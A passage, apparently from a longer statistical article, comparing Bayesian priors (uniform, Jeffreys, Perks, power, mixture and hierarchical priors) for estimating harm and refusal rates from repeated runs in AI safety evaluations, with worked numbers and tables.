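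The main objection to a uniform prior is that it expresses "no preference" only on the scale where it is defined. Suppose an attacker sends the same prompt ten times. If the harm rate per run is $\theta$, the probability of at least one harmful answer is $1-(1-\theta)^{10}$. A uniform prior on $\theta$ implies a 93% chance that this probability is above one half. An evaluator who instead put a uniform prior on the ten-attempt probability would get a different posterior from the same runs, and would be equally justified in claiming ignorance.

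**Jeffreys.** The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule that gives the same answer on every scale. *Theory of Probability revisited* (2008), a commentary on his best-known book, credits the book with the general principle: derive the prior from the sampling distribution, using the Fisher information. This quantity measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to a small change in the rate. For one run with two possible outcomes,

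$$I(\theta) = \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}, \qquad p(\theta) \propto \sqrt{I(\theta)} = \theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$$

which is Beta(1/2, 1/2). An evaluator who applies the rule to the log-odds or to the ten-attempt figure gets the same prior, expressed on the new scale.

Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, accept the Jeffreys rule for ordinary models with one unknown parameter but say they know of no model with several unknown parameters for which they would recommend it. Their example has 1,000 categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. The Jeffreys prior adds half an observation to every category, including the 998 empty ones. The two categories that contain all the data then have a combined posterior mean probability of 4/503, or 0.8%. The uniform prior does worse, giving them a combined 0.5%.

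**Perks.** The prior named after the actuary Wilfred Perks avoids this by fixing the concentration at one and dividing it among the categories. In the same example, the posterior means are about 50% and 25% for the two observed categories and 1/4,000 for each empty one.

Berger and colleagues derive this prior differently. If only one category mattered, they would use the posterior Beta($x + 1/2$, $n - x + 1/2$) for its rate, where $x$ is its count in $n$ runs. With more than two categories, no single Dirichlet prior with equal parameters gives that posterior for every category. They therefore looked for the parameter that brings the posteriors closest to these targets on average, measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average log-ratio of two densities). In their calculations for $K$ = 10 to 1,000 categories, the best value was about 0.8/$K$, which they round to 1/$K$.

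In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) argues that the Perks prior is inadequate when some counts are zero. For example, with three outcome categories and ten runs without harm, it gives a 50% probability that the harm rate is below 0.9%. Ten runs seem too few to support that. Under the uniform prior, the median harm rate is 5.6%. Tuyl sees no need to depart from the uniform prior, and attributes its use with several categories to Jeffreys himself. The name "Jeffreys prior" therefore refers to Jeffreys's general rule, not his proposal for this case.

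The **Haldane prior** adds nothing to the counts, so the posterior mean equals the observed share. With two categories, it is uniform on the log-odds. With three, its density is proportional to $1/(\theta_1\theta_2\theta_3)$, which has an infinite integral, so the prior is improper, meaning it is not a probability distribution. The posterior is proper only if every category has at least one run, which rules this prior out for evaluations that find no harm.

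### No harm in 100 runs

Take 100 runs of one prompt with no harmful answer, and two categories, harmful and other. Under the uniform prior the posterior is Beta(1, 101), so the probability that the harm rate exceeds $x$ is $(1-x)^{101}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of

$$x = 1 - 0.05^{1/101} = 2.9\%$$

With no harm observed in 100 trials, the posterior under the Jeffreys prior is Beta(0.5, 100.5), and its upper bound is 1.9%. The uniform and Jeffreys priors differ more, in relative terms, in their posterior means, which are 0.98% and 0.50% respectively. Under Haldane's prior, the posterior density is proportional to $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{99}$, which has infinite area near zero, so there is no mean or bound to report.

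Replacing Haldane's zeros with a very small number hides the problem without solving it. After a hundred runs with no observed harm, a Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior gives a proper posterior with a 96% probability that the harm rate is below one in 10,000. With Beta(0.001, 0.001), the probability is 99.6%. A hundred runs cannot justify that confidence. Berger and colleagues warn about this substitution. Where the improper prior fails, a vague proper prior gives an essentially arbitrary answer that depends on how vague it is, and the failure is harder to notice because the software returns a number.

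The rule of three gives almost the same bound as the uniform prior. It puts the 95% upper limit at $3/n$ after $n$ trials with no events, or 3% for the 100 runs here. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, trace the rule to the exact one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, which is 2.95% for 100 runs. They find that only two of the common default priors agree with the rule, the uniform prior and one proposed by Arnold Zellner, and they count this in favor of the uniform prior.

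If an evaluator wants an upper bound that also holds up in repeated sampling, a prior that agrees with an exact limit has an advantage. But the exact limit is conservative by design, and a prior that matches it at the upper bound can still give a poor estimate of the rate itself.

Tuyl and colleagues also reject extending the rule of three to treat three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a future sample. The rule limits the event rate, but the number of events in a sample also varies by chance around the number expected from that rate. With a uniform prior and 100 clean runs, the probability of more than three harmful answers in the next 100 is 5.9%, so three falls slightly short of a 95% limit. The probability of at least one harmful answer is 50% under the uniform prior and 29% under the Jeffreys prior. An evaluator's odds that the next 100 runs will also be clean therefore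 depend considerably on the choice of prior, which most reports mention only in a footnote, if at all.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a related argument against choosing a default because it looks cautious. Upper bounds and noninformative priors can backfire when the resulting numbers are used in a further prediction or decision. Suppose an evaluator runs a model 100 times without a safety filter and 10,000 times with it, and sees no harm in either set. Under the uniform prior, the posterior means are 1/102, or 0.98%, and 1/10,002, or 0.01%. Comparing them would suggest that the filter removed 99% of the harm, although none was observed even without it. The cautious estimate for the unfiltered model thus produces an optimistic estimate of the filter's effect. The paper recommends being candid instead of conservative, by putting the available information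 into the prior and using the whole posterior distribution.

### How the categories change the answer

Default priors give all categories equal parameters, so the prior on harm depends on how many categories the evaluator has defined. The prior mean of the harm rate is 1/2 with the categories "harmful" and "other", and 1/3 with refusal, harmful answer and harmless answer. If the evaluator splits harmful answers into three subtypes, say weapons, fraud and harassment, there are five categories and the prior mean of the total harm rate is 3/5, even though the model hasn't changed.

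The same thing happens after the runs. As Kher and colleagues note in extending their method to several categories, the total rate for any set of categories has a beta distribution under a Dirichlet posterior, and its first parameter is the sum of theirs. With a uniform prior on five categories and 100 clean runs, the total harm rate follows Beta(3, 102). The upper bounds compare as follows:

| Prior | Harmful, other | Refused, harmful, harmless | Harm split into three subtypes |
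|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.9% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Jeffreys | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Perks | 1.9% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Haldane | none | none | none |

An evaluator with a uniform prior can double the reported bound on the harm rate by adding two harm labels that no run received. Splitting the other outcomes has much less effect. If the evaluator divides refusals into three kinds and keeps harm as one category, the bound falls only from 2.9% to 2.8%, because the extra prior counts are added to a category that already has many runs.

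The Perks prior is the least sensitive of the three to the labels. Its total is fixed, but harm's share of that total still depends on them.

One remedy is to set the prior on the total harm rate first, then divide its parameter among the subtypes. With three subtypes, Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) becomes Dirichlet(1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1), and the posterior for total harm is the same before and after the split. An evaluator who cares only about harm can also merge all other outcomes into one category, leaving two. Either way, someone has to decide which grouping is basic, and assigning equal parameters doesn't determine that choice.

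### Sets of priors

The statistician Peter Walley proposed a more radical reply in the 1990s, the imprecise Dirichlet model. It drops the equal shares. The evaluator fixes only the concentration $s$ and considers every way of dividing it:

$$\text{Dirichlet}(s t_1, \ldots, s t_K), \qquad t_i > 0, \quad \sum_i t_i = 1$$

Each division is a separate prior with a separate posterior, and the evaluator reports the range of the results. For a category with $n_i$ runs out of $N$, the posterior mean lies between

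$$\frac{n_i}{N+s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{n_i + s}{N+s}$$

These limits do not depend on the number of categories. If the evaluator splits harm into subtypes, their combined share of the concentration still ranges from almost zero to almost one, so the limits for total harm stay the same.

Walley suggested setting $s$ to 1 or 2. With $s = 1$ and no harm in 100 runs, the posterior mean is between 0 and 1/101, or 0.99%. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is highest when nearly all the prior weight is on harm. The posterior is then close to Beta(1, 100) and the bound is 2.95%, which is again the Clopper–Pearson limit. With $s = 2$, the bound rises to 4.6%. For $s = 1$, the probability of at least one harmful answer in the next 100 runs is between 0 and 50%.

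That last range is a fair statement of what 100 clean runs show when the evaluator assumes nothing else, though it will disappoint anyone who wanted a forecast. The model has two weaknesses. The upper bound depends on $s$, which the evaluator still has to choose. The set also includes priors that few people would defend for a safety-trained model, such as one under which nearly every run is expected to be harmful, and these priors determine the upper bound when no harm is observed.

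A narrower set of priors avoids the second weakness. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) let the assessor state an interval for each parameter of the prior. They argue that choosing a single prior is often controversial because it presents uncertain knowledge as exact. Their method, HIP-LLM, comes from software reliability engineering. It estimates the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, with tasks in the proportions expected in actual use.

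They introduce the idea with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10 throws. A single Beta(2, 2) prior gives a posterior mean of 5/14, or 0.36. If both parameters can lie anywhere from 1 to 3, the posterior mean lies between 4/14 and 6/14, or 0.29 and 0.43. (The paper prints a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which does not match its stated intervals.)

The full HIP-LLM method uses a prior that links the success rates of related tasks. The assessor gives intervals for four numbers that govern the average rate in a domain and how closely the task types cluster around it. For every threshold, HIP-LLM finds the lowest and highest posterior probability that the success rate is below it, across all the priors these intervals allow. The two curves are lower and upper bounds on the posterior cumulative distribution of the success rate.

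Suppose an evaluator is willing to defend any Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) prior on the harm rate for one prompt, with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1 and $\beta$ between 1 and 20. After 100 runs with no observed harm, the probability that the harm rate is below 1% lies between 64% and 98%, depending on the prior. If deployment required a probability of at least 60%, the model would pass under every prior in this set. If it required 95%, the model would pass under some priors and fail under others, so the evaluator would need more runs or better prior information.

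The interval endpoints are also judgments, and an evaluator could choose them to get a convenient envelope, but readers can at least see them and object. Like the simpler methods, HIP-LLM assumes that the judge labels every outcome correctly and that tasks are independent, so its envelope does not include errors from mislabeled outcomes or dependence between tasks.

### Five refusals in five runs, on every prompt

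The prior can matter even more when an evaluator spreads the runs over many prompts. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 harmful prompts in all of five runs. Under a uniform prior the posterior for each refusal rate is Beta(6, 1), and the probability that the rate exceeds 95% is

$$1 - 0.95^6 = 0.265$$

After 500 refusals in 500 runs, the expected number of prompts with a refusal rate above 95% is only about 26. If the prompts have independent priors, the 95% credible interval for that number is about 18 to 35. This interval looks precise, and it nearly rules out that the model reliably refuses most of the benchmark.

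The arithmetic is correct. Five refusals are weak evidence about whether the refusal rate is above 95%, since they have probability 0.59 at a rate of 90% and 0.95 at 99%. The prior therefore largely determines the estimate for each of the 100 prompts. With independent priors, refusals on 99 prompts have no effect on the estimate for the last one, although most people would take them as a sign of how the model treats such requests. A hierarchical prior lets results on the other prompts inform each estimate.

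The table gives the expected number of prompts above 95% when the model refuses in every run:

| Runs per prompt | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 14 | 38 |
| 2 | 14 | 37 | 82 |
| 5 | 26 | 54 | 89 |
| 50 | 93 | 98 | 100 |

The first runs increase the disagreement between the priors. The outer columns differ by 33 prompts before any run and by 68 after two refusals per prompt. This is because a couple of refusals are enough to rule out low values under a prior that concentrates on rates near zero and one, while the uniform prior still gives substantial probability to rates of 70% or 80%. The gap is 63 prompts after five runs and still about 7 after 50.

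Kher and colleagues measured this sensitivity on real outputs in an appendix to their study of GPT-4o mini on JailbreakBench. They repeated the analysis with five Beta($a$, $a$) priors, setting $a$ to 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. Their reference value was the observed count of 95 prompts above the 95% threshold. For each prior, they averaged the absolute difference between the expected count and this reference over 1,000 simulated evaluations. They then subtracted the smallest average difference from the largest.

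With two runs per prompt, the errors under the five priors differed by up to 65 prompts out of 100, and with five runs per prompt, by up to 60. When an adaptive rule chose which prompt to run next, the difference was about 70 at both budgets. The table above uses no data from GPT-4o mini, but its values for a model that always refuses, 68 and 63, are close to the first two figures. GPT-4o mini refused slightly less often than such a model.

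The prior mattered far less on the other three benchmarks in the study. With runs divided evenly at five per task, the errors differed between priors by 3.3 out of 27 web-search questions, 1.8 out of 15 simulated household tasks, and 4.9 out of 80 comparisons between two models' replies. Many of those tasks produced both successes and failures, which move the posterior away from 0% and 100% whatever the prior. Safety evaluations are usually harder because their outcomes are nearly unanimous and the threshold is close to 100%. Kher and colleagues similarly explain that the posterior count is still far below 95 at these budgets, and that the errors differ according to how much of that gap each prior closes before any runs.

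### Does refusal call for a U-shaped prior?

Kher and colleagues chose a U-shaped Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for JailbreakBench because they expected a model to refuse a given prompt either almost always or almost never.

The JailbreakBench results somewhat support this, as does Larsen's experiment, in which between 76% and 87% of the harmful prompts got the same label on all five seeds at temperature 1.0. Five runs would agree on 33% of prompts if refusal rates followed a uniform distribution, 49% under Beta(0.5, 0.5), and 83% under Beta(0.1, 0.1). By this measure, the prior that Kher and colleagues chose puts too little weight on rates near 0 and 1.

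But the most extreme prior is not always the best choice. Beta(0.1, 0.1) does well on JailbreakBench because the model refuses nearly all those prompts nearly all the time. Suppose instead that a model refuses every prompt on 93% of runs, so that no prompt is above the 95% threshold. After five runs per prompt, the expected number of prompts above the threshold would average about 66 under Beta(0.1, 0.1), or two thirds of the benchmark, and about 19 under the uniform prior. Refusal rates like 93% are plausible for borderline requests and for prompts that attackers have reworded to get past a model's training, which are often the prompts evaluators most want to test.

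The stated reason also doesn't fully justify the prior. Beta(0.5, 0.5) is symmetric, so before any run it makes "almost never refused" as probable as "almost always refused". That may suit a mixture of harmful and benign prompts, but if every prompt is harmful and the model is safety-trained, most people would put much more probability on high refusal rates. Kher and colleagues also used this prior in their sequential experiments on all four benchmarks, to give the algorithms a common starting point. In those experiments the prior was a convention, and the argument about refusal did not apply.

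The argument does not apply well to harm rates. A model may well refuse a given prompt nearly always or nearly never, but few people expect it to give harmful help nearly always. A Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior on the harm rate puts 14% probability on a rate above 95%, the same as on a rate below 5%. An evaluator who believes that harm is rare needs an asymmetric prior with its weight near zero, rather than a symmetric default.

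## Priors from stated bounds, earlier models and other prompts

Evaluators can build a more informative prior than the default from expert judgment, runs of an earlier model, or the other prompts in the benchmark. Such a prior can influence the estimate as much as hundreds of runs would, so it can hide a real change in the model.

### Bounds that an expert is sure of

Few people can say what the parameters of a Dirichlet prior should be, but many can name a limit that they would be astonished to see broken. Evans, Guttman and Li (2017), in *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference*, turn such limits into a prior. With two categories, the expert first gives a lower and an upper bound that hold with "virtual certainty", which the method reads as a prior probability of, say, 0.99. The expert then chooses the mode $\xi$, the most probable value of the rate,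 for which the midpoint of the bounds is a natural choice. Only the strength of the prior is still open, and a single number $\tau$ sets it:

$$\alpha = 1 + \tau\xi, \qquad \beta = 1 + \tau(1-\xi)$$

At $\tau = 0$ the prior is uniform. As $\tau$ grows, the prior narrows around the mode and more of its probability falls between the bounds. Bisection finds the right value of $\tau$ by starting with one value that is too small and one that is too large. It tests the value halfway between them, keeps the half that contains the answer, and repeats. For bounds of 25% and 75% with a mode of 50%, Evans and colleagues reach $\tau = 22$ after seven steps. This gives a Beta(12, 12) prior, with 99.3% of its probability between the bounds.

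With three categories, the expert can give a lower bound $l_i$ for each rate, as long as the bounds add up to less than one. Each rate then also has an upper bound, because the other rates must leave room for it:

$$u_i = 1 - \sum_{j \neq i} l_j$$

Suppose an expert is sure that a model refuses a certain prompt at least 90% of the time but gives no bounds on the rates of harmful and harmless answers. The lower bounds for refusal, harmful answer and harmless answer are then 0.9, 0 and 0, so the upper bounds are 1, 0.1 and 0.1. The allowed region is a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). Evans and colleagues suggest using its center as the prior's mode, which is 93.3% for refusal and 3.3% for each kind of answer. The prior probability that the refusal rate is at least 90% is 1% at $\tau = 0$, 84% at 150, 96% at 300 and 99% at about 480. Setting $\tau = 480$ gives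 the prior Dirichlet(449, 17, 17).

The expert may not recognize it. It is worth 483 runs, and it puts the harm rate between 2.1% and 5.3% with 95% probability, although the expert never mentioned harm. The choice of mode causes most of this. The center of the triangle lies close to the 90% limit, so the prior has to be very narrow to keep 99% of its probability above it. An expert who thinks that constant refusal is the most probable case can put the mode at the corner instead:

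| Mode | Prior | Worth in runs | Prior mean of harm rate | After 100 runs without harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center of the region | Dirichlet(449, 17, 17) | 483 | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Constant refusal | Dirichlet(62.5, 1, 1) | 64.5 | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Both priors satisfy "at least 90%" equally well, but their posterior means for the harm rate differ by a factor of almost five. Before starting any runs, an evaluator using this method should show the expert what the finished prior implies about the harm rate.

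Adding an upper bound on harm can also impose bounds the expert never stated, because the method only allows regions whose edges all have the same length. If the expert adds that harm is at most 1%, the formulas force the harmless rate to be at least 9% and the refusal rate to be at most 91%. It is safer to use only two categories, harm and everything else. With a mode of zero and an upper bound of 1% for harm, the method then gives Beta(1, 458), which has a mean of 0.2%.

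Evans and colleagues also require every parameter to be at least one, because smaller values make the density infinite at a rate of 0 or 1. This rules out the Jeffreys prior and every other U-shaped prior. An older method by van Dorp and Mazzuchi, which starts from stated quantiles, can give parameters below one. Evans and colleagues consider this a drawback, but evaluators may need such parameters for refusal rates.

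The most serious mistake is to apply a bound to the wrong quantity. An expert may be sure that a model refuses at least 90% of the harmful requests in a benchmark without being sure that it refuses each one at least 90% of the time. Suppose an evaluator gives every prompt the prior Dirichlet(449, 17, 17), and the model answers one of them in all 50 runs. The posterior mean refusal rate for that prompt is still 449/533, or 84%. Evans and colleagues advise testing whether the counts contradict the prior and, if they do, choosing a smaller $\tau$.

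### Counts from an earlier model

Developers often release a new version of a model that evaluators have already tested. The simplest way to use the old results is to add them to the prior as pseudo-counts, treating each earlier run as if it came from the new model.

Hariri and colleagues tested this in a simulation. They created eight artificial models, each with its own success rates on 30 questions, and then slightly changed the distribution behind each model's rates to imitate an update. The ranking changed in about 86% of 50,000 simulated updates. With only a few new runs per question, adding results from the old versions gave more accurate rankings than a uniform prior did. But with 16 old runs per question, the rankings became less accurate than those from a uniform prior as new runs came in, because the old results kept pulling the estimates toward the old ranking. They suggest the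 same approach for a fine-tuned model and its base model, or for a compressed model and the original, but leave guidelines on the number of old runs to future work.

Sixteen runs per question is a small number compared with what a safety evaluator may have on file. Suppose an earlier model gave 10 harmful answers in 10,000 runs, and the evaluator uses these counts as the prior, Beta(10, 9,990). The new version then gives 5 harmful answers in 100 runs. The posterior mean of its harm rate is

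$$\frac{10 + 5}{10{,}000 + 100} = 0.15\%$$

with a 95% credible interval from 0.08% to 0.23%. Even at the top of that interval, a model would give five or more harmful answers in 100 runs less than once in 200,000 evaluations. The new version is almost certainly worse than the old one, but the estimate has hardly moved from 0.10%.

The power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000, reduces the weight of the old data. It is mainly used in clinical trials, where statisticians want to borrow information from earlier patients. *From priors to performance* (2026) gives it in this form:

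$$p(\theta \mid D_0, a_0) \;\propto\; L(\theta \mid D_0)^{a_0}\; \pi_0(\theta)$$

Here $D_0$ is the old data, $L$ is their likelihood, and $\pi_0$ is the initial prior that the evaluator would have used without them. The discount $a_0$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the old data have no effect, and at 1 they count in full. For harm counts the formula only multiplies the old counts by $a_0$. With $x_0$ harmful answers in $n_0$ old runs and an initial prior of Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$), it gives

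$$\text{Beta}\big(\alpha + a_0 x_0,\;\; \beta + a_0 (n_0 - x_0)\big)$$

Each old data set can have its own discount, as in *hdbayes* (2025), which describes a software package for such priors. An evaluator could give data from last month's version of a model more weight than data from last year's.

In the example, a discount of 0.01 gives the 10,000 old runs the weight of 100. If the initial prior adds nothing, the prior becomes Beta(0.1, 99.9), and the posterior mean after the 5 harmful answers is 5.1/200, or 2.6%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 5%, so the change in the harm rate is now visible.

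When harm is rare, an evaluator who discounts data from an earlier model to be careful can end up with a more optimistic prior. Old data with a harm rate of 0.1%, discounted to the weight of 100 runs, count as only 0.1 harmful answers and give a Beta(0.1, 99.9) prior. This prior puts a 66% probability on a harm rate below one in 10,000, whereas the full old data give such low rates practically no probability. Starting from a uniform prior prevents this by raising the first parameter to 1.1, but 1 of that 1.1 comes from the uniform prior and only 0.1 from the earlier model.

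### Choosing the discount

The right discount depends on how much harm rates change between versions. *ANPP* (2024) credits Chen and Ibrahim with an exact link between the discount and the variance in a hierarchical model, that is, a model in which the old and new rates come from a common distribution. A simple version follows from a normal approximation. Let $s^2$ be the variance of a single run's outcome and $v$ the variance of the change in the rate from one version to the next. The old average then predicts the new rate with variance $s^2/n_0 + v$, while under the power prior the variance is $s^2/(a_0 n_0)$. Setting the two equal gives

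$$a_0 = \frac{1}{1 + n_0 v / s^2}$$

At a harm rate of 0.1%, $s^2$ is about 0.001. If the rate typically changes by 0.1 percentage points between versions, the discount is 0.09, and the 10,000 old runs are worth about 900 new ones. If it typically changes by 0.3 points, the discount is 0.011 and the old runs are worth about 110. The approximation is rough for rates this close to zero, but it shows that old runs, however many there are, can never be worth more than $s^2/v$ new ones. That limit is 1,000 in the first case and about 110 in the second, so increasing the number of old runs from 10,000 to a million would add little.

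Evaluators who don't know how much rates change can give the discount its own prior and estimate it from the data. Suppose the discount has a uniform prior and the harm rate has a uniform initial prior. If 5 of 100 new runs produce harmful answers, the probability that the discount is below 0.02 is about 95%, which is sensible because the new data conflict with the old. Agreement has a much weaker effect. If none of the 100 new runs produces harm, the discount rises only from a prior mean of 0.50 to a posterior mean of 0.51.

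More data would not remove this asymmetry. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that as both data sets grow, the discounting parameter goes to zero if they conflict but does not go to one if they agree. The result holds for normal data and approximately for binomial data. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves a similar result for generalized linear models, a broad family that includes logistic regression. In the limit, any difference between the old and new rates sends the parameter to zero. Shen therefore proposes ways to choose a prior for the parameter that encourages borrowing when the data agree and limits it when they conflict. The resulting priors are often far from uniform.

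### Robust mixture priors

A robust mixture prior keeps the old data at full strength but allows for the possibility that they are irrelevant. It combines an informative prior and a vague one:

$$p(\theta) = \gamma\, p_{\text{old}}(\theta) + (1-\gamma)\, p_{\text{vague}}(\theta)$$

As *From priors to performance* explains, the data update the weight $\gamma$ as well as the two parts. If $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{vague}}$ are the probabilities that the two parts gave to the new counts in advance, the new weight is

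$$\tilde\gamma = \frac{\gamma\, m_{\text{old}}}{\gamma\, m_{\text{old}} + (1-\gamma)\, m_{\text{vague}}}$$

Suppose the evaluator gives 90% weight to Beta(10, 9,990) and 10% to a uniform prior. The table compares the posterior means of the harm rate with those from the two earlier priors:

| Harmful answers in 100 new runs | Old counts in full | Old counts cut to 100 runs | Mixture | Weight left on old counts |
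|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.10% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.55% | 0.13% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 1.05% | 0.64% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.55% | 3.4% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.15% | 2.55% | 5.9% | 0.01% |

The mixture uses nearly all of the old information when the new runs agree with it and almost none when they clearly conflict. The switch between the two is abrupt. The third harmful answer raises the estimate from 0.64% to 3.4%, so a single labelling error by the judge can change the reported rate by a factor of five.

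The vague part also affects when the mixture stops relying on the old counts. A uniform prior treats 2 harmful answers in 100 as no more probable than 50 or 90, so it gains little weight when 2 occur. If the evaluator instead used Beta(1, 20), which has a mean of about 5%, the weight on the old counts after two harmful answers would be 27% rather than 81%. When harm is rare, a mixture whose vague part favors low rates therefore responds to a change earlier than one whose vague part is uniform. Of the three priors in the table, the mixture is best when an update may have either left the model's safety training intact or broken it. A fixed discount is better when the rate drifts a little with every version.

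### Learning from the other prompts

Evaluators can form a prior for a new model with no history by using its results across the benchmark's many prompts. With a hierarchical prior, they treat the per-prompt rates as draws from a common distribution and estimate that distribution from all the runs.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes two versions in a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The first works on the log-odds, or logit, scale, where a rate $\theta$ becomes $\ln(\theta/(1-\theta))$. A rate of 50% becomes zero, and the scale extends without limit in both directions, so a normal distribution fits on it. For prompt $m$, with $r_m$ successes in $N_m$ runs,

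$$\text{logit}(\theta_m) = \mu + \sigma z_m, \qquad z_m \sim \text{Normal}(0, 1), \qquad r_m \sim \text{Binomial}(N_m, \theta_m)$$

The number $\mu$ describes a typical prompt, and $\sigma$ describes how much the prompts differ. By default, $\mu$ has a Normal(0, 1.5) prior and $\sigma$ has an exponential prior with mean 1.

The second version handles several categories at once. The common distribution is a Dirichlet with average rates $\bar\theta$ and concentration $\kappa$:

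$$\bar\theta \sim \text{Dirichlet}(1, 1, 1), \qquad \kappa \sim \text{Gamma}(2,\, 0.1), \qquad \theta_m \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\kappa\bar\theta)$$

The counts on each prompt then follow a multinomial distribution, as before. The gamma prior has a mean of 20, so before any runs, the other prompts together are expected to count as much as about 20 runs of the prompt being estimated. Because this version ignores the order of the categories, Pilditch uses it as a fallback for graded scores, and it suits refusals, harmful answers and harmless answers.

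For given values of $\bar\theta$ and $\kappa$, the posterior mean for category $k$ on prompt $m$, which had $n_{mk}$ runs in that category, is

$$\frac{\kappa\bar\theta_k + n_{mk}}{\kappa + N_m}$$

This is partial pooling. The estimate lies between the prompt's own share and the common average, and it moves closer to the prompt's own share as the number of runs increases. Suppose a large benchmark has taught the evaluator that the average refusal rate is 90% and that $\kappa$ is about 10. For four of its prompts the estimates are:

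| Prompt | Refusals | Observed share | Separate uniform prior | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 100% | 86% | 93% |
| B | 3 of 5 | 60% | 57% | 80% |
| C | 49 of 50 | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| D | 30 of 50 | 60% | 60% | 65% |

The model refused B and D at the same rate, but pooling moves B by 20 points and D by only 5. If a prompt's refusal rate were 85%, two answers in five runs could easily be due to chance, but 20 answers in 50 runs could not. A full analysis also averages over the uncertainty in $\bar\theta$ and $\kappa$, which requires simulation.

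In the earlier example, where a model refused each of 100 prompts in all five runs, the hierarchical Dirichlet prior, with refusals and answers as its two categories, raises the expected number of prompts with refusal rates above 95% from 26 to about 99. The higher figure depends on the assumption that the prompts are exchangeable, which means that before the runs the evaluator has no reason to expect any of them to behave differently from the rest. If ten of the prompts contain a known jailbreak (wording designed to defeat safety training), the assumption is false and 99 is too high.

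The default settings of such software also need checking when harm is rare. To keep its calculations stable, Pilditch's package limits every per-prompt rate to between about 0.25% and 99.75%, so its estimate of the benchmark harm rate can never fall below that minimum, no matter how many clean runs the evaluator makes. Pilditch recommends centering the prior for $\mu$ on an earlier result where there is one, which combines information from earlier models with information from other prompts. However, an earlier harm rate of 0.1% would put the center at −6.9 on the log-odds scale, below the package's cutoff of −6.

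In Pilditch's simulations, the logit version and a beta-binomial version (the Dirichlet version with two categories) gave equally good estimates for average rates from 10% to 90%. The logit version was better overall because its calculations were far more reliable. When every prompt had a rate of exactly 0 or exactly 1, neither version's intervals ever contained the true value. This is expected, since a posterior over rates strictly between 0 and 1 will practically never produce an interval that includes either end, but it means these intervals can't be used to determine whether harm is impossible.

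### HiBayES

The best-known hierarchical method for AI evaluations also comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) fits hierarchical models on the logit scale with as many levels as the data have, such as runs within tasks, tasks within subject areas, and subject areas within AI models. The paper presents the method as especially useful when an evaluation has fewer than about 20 data points, as can happen when agent tasks cost hundreds of dollars each.

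In the first HiBayES case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated success rates of 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, close to the raw rates. It differed more from a plain average on overall performance. The plain average is about 78%, because it weights every question equally and most of the questions were about reasoning. HiBayES weights the two subject areas equally, so it put the overall rate midway between them, with an interval wide enough to span both.

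The third case is closer to repeated safety runs. Four AI models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with about ten runs per task. Most tasks had success rates of either 0% or 100%. A statistical model that gives all similar tasks the same rate cannot produce this pattern, so Luettgau and colleagues used a beta-binomial model, in which every task has its own rate. According to the AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary, the beta-binomial model fitted the data better than the plain binomial model, based on an estimate of how well each would predict new data. Refusal rates on harmful prompts are similarly split between the extremes, so a beta-binomial model would probably fit them better too.

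The method handled ten runs per task on GAIA, but that data set contained 11,650 runs in total, so the result is weak evidence that 20 runs are enough when there is nothing else to pool with. A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, tested smaller amounts of data directly. Its estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. This stability is useful but doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an estimate that came entirely from the prior wouldn't change with the amount of data at all.

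With few runs, the prior on the differences between groups largely determines how much the estimates are pooled. In the first case, Luettgau and colleagues gave the standard deviation between subject areas a prior that strongly favors values around 0.1 or below. The coding and reasoning results were 1.8 apart on the same log-odds scale, and it took thousands of answers to outweigh the prior. With only ten answers per area and success rates near 50%, a standard deviation of 0.1 would give each area's own data a weight of about 2% and the shared average the rest. A standard deviation of 1 would raise the weight of the area's own data to 71%. An evaluator with a small data set should therefore report this prior as prominently as the result, and show how the result changes when the prior is wider.

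*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a beta-binomial hierarchy, in which the prior steadies the estimate for a task with few questions, whose score would otherwise vary a lot by chance. This is clearly useful for a leaderboard, but in a safety evaluation the unusual result that the prior pulls toward the average may be the one that matters.

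### When the exception is the danger

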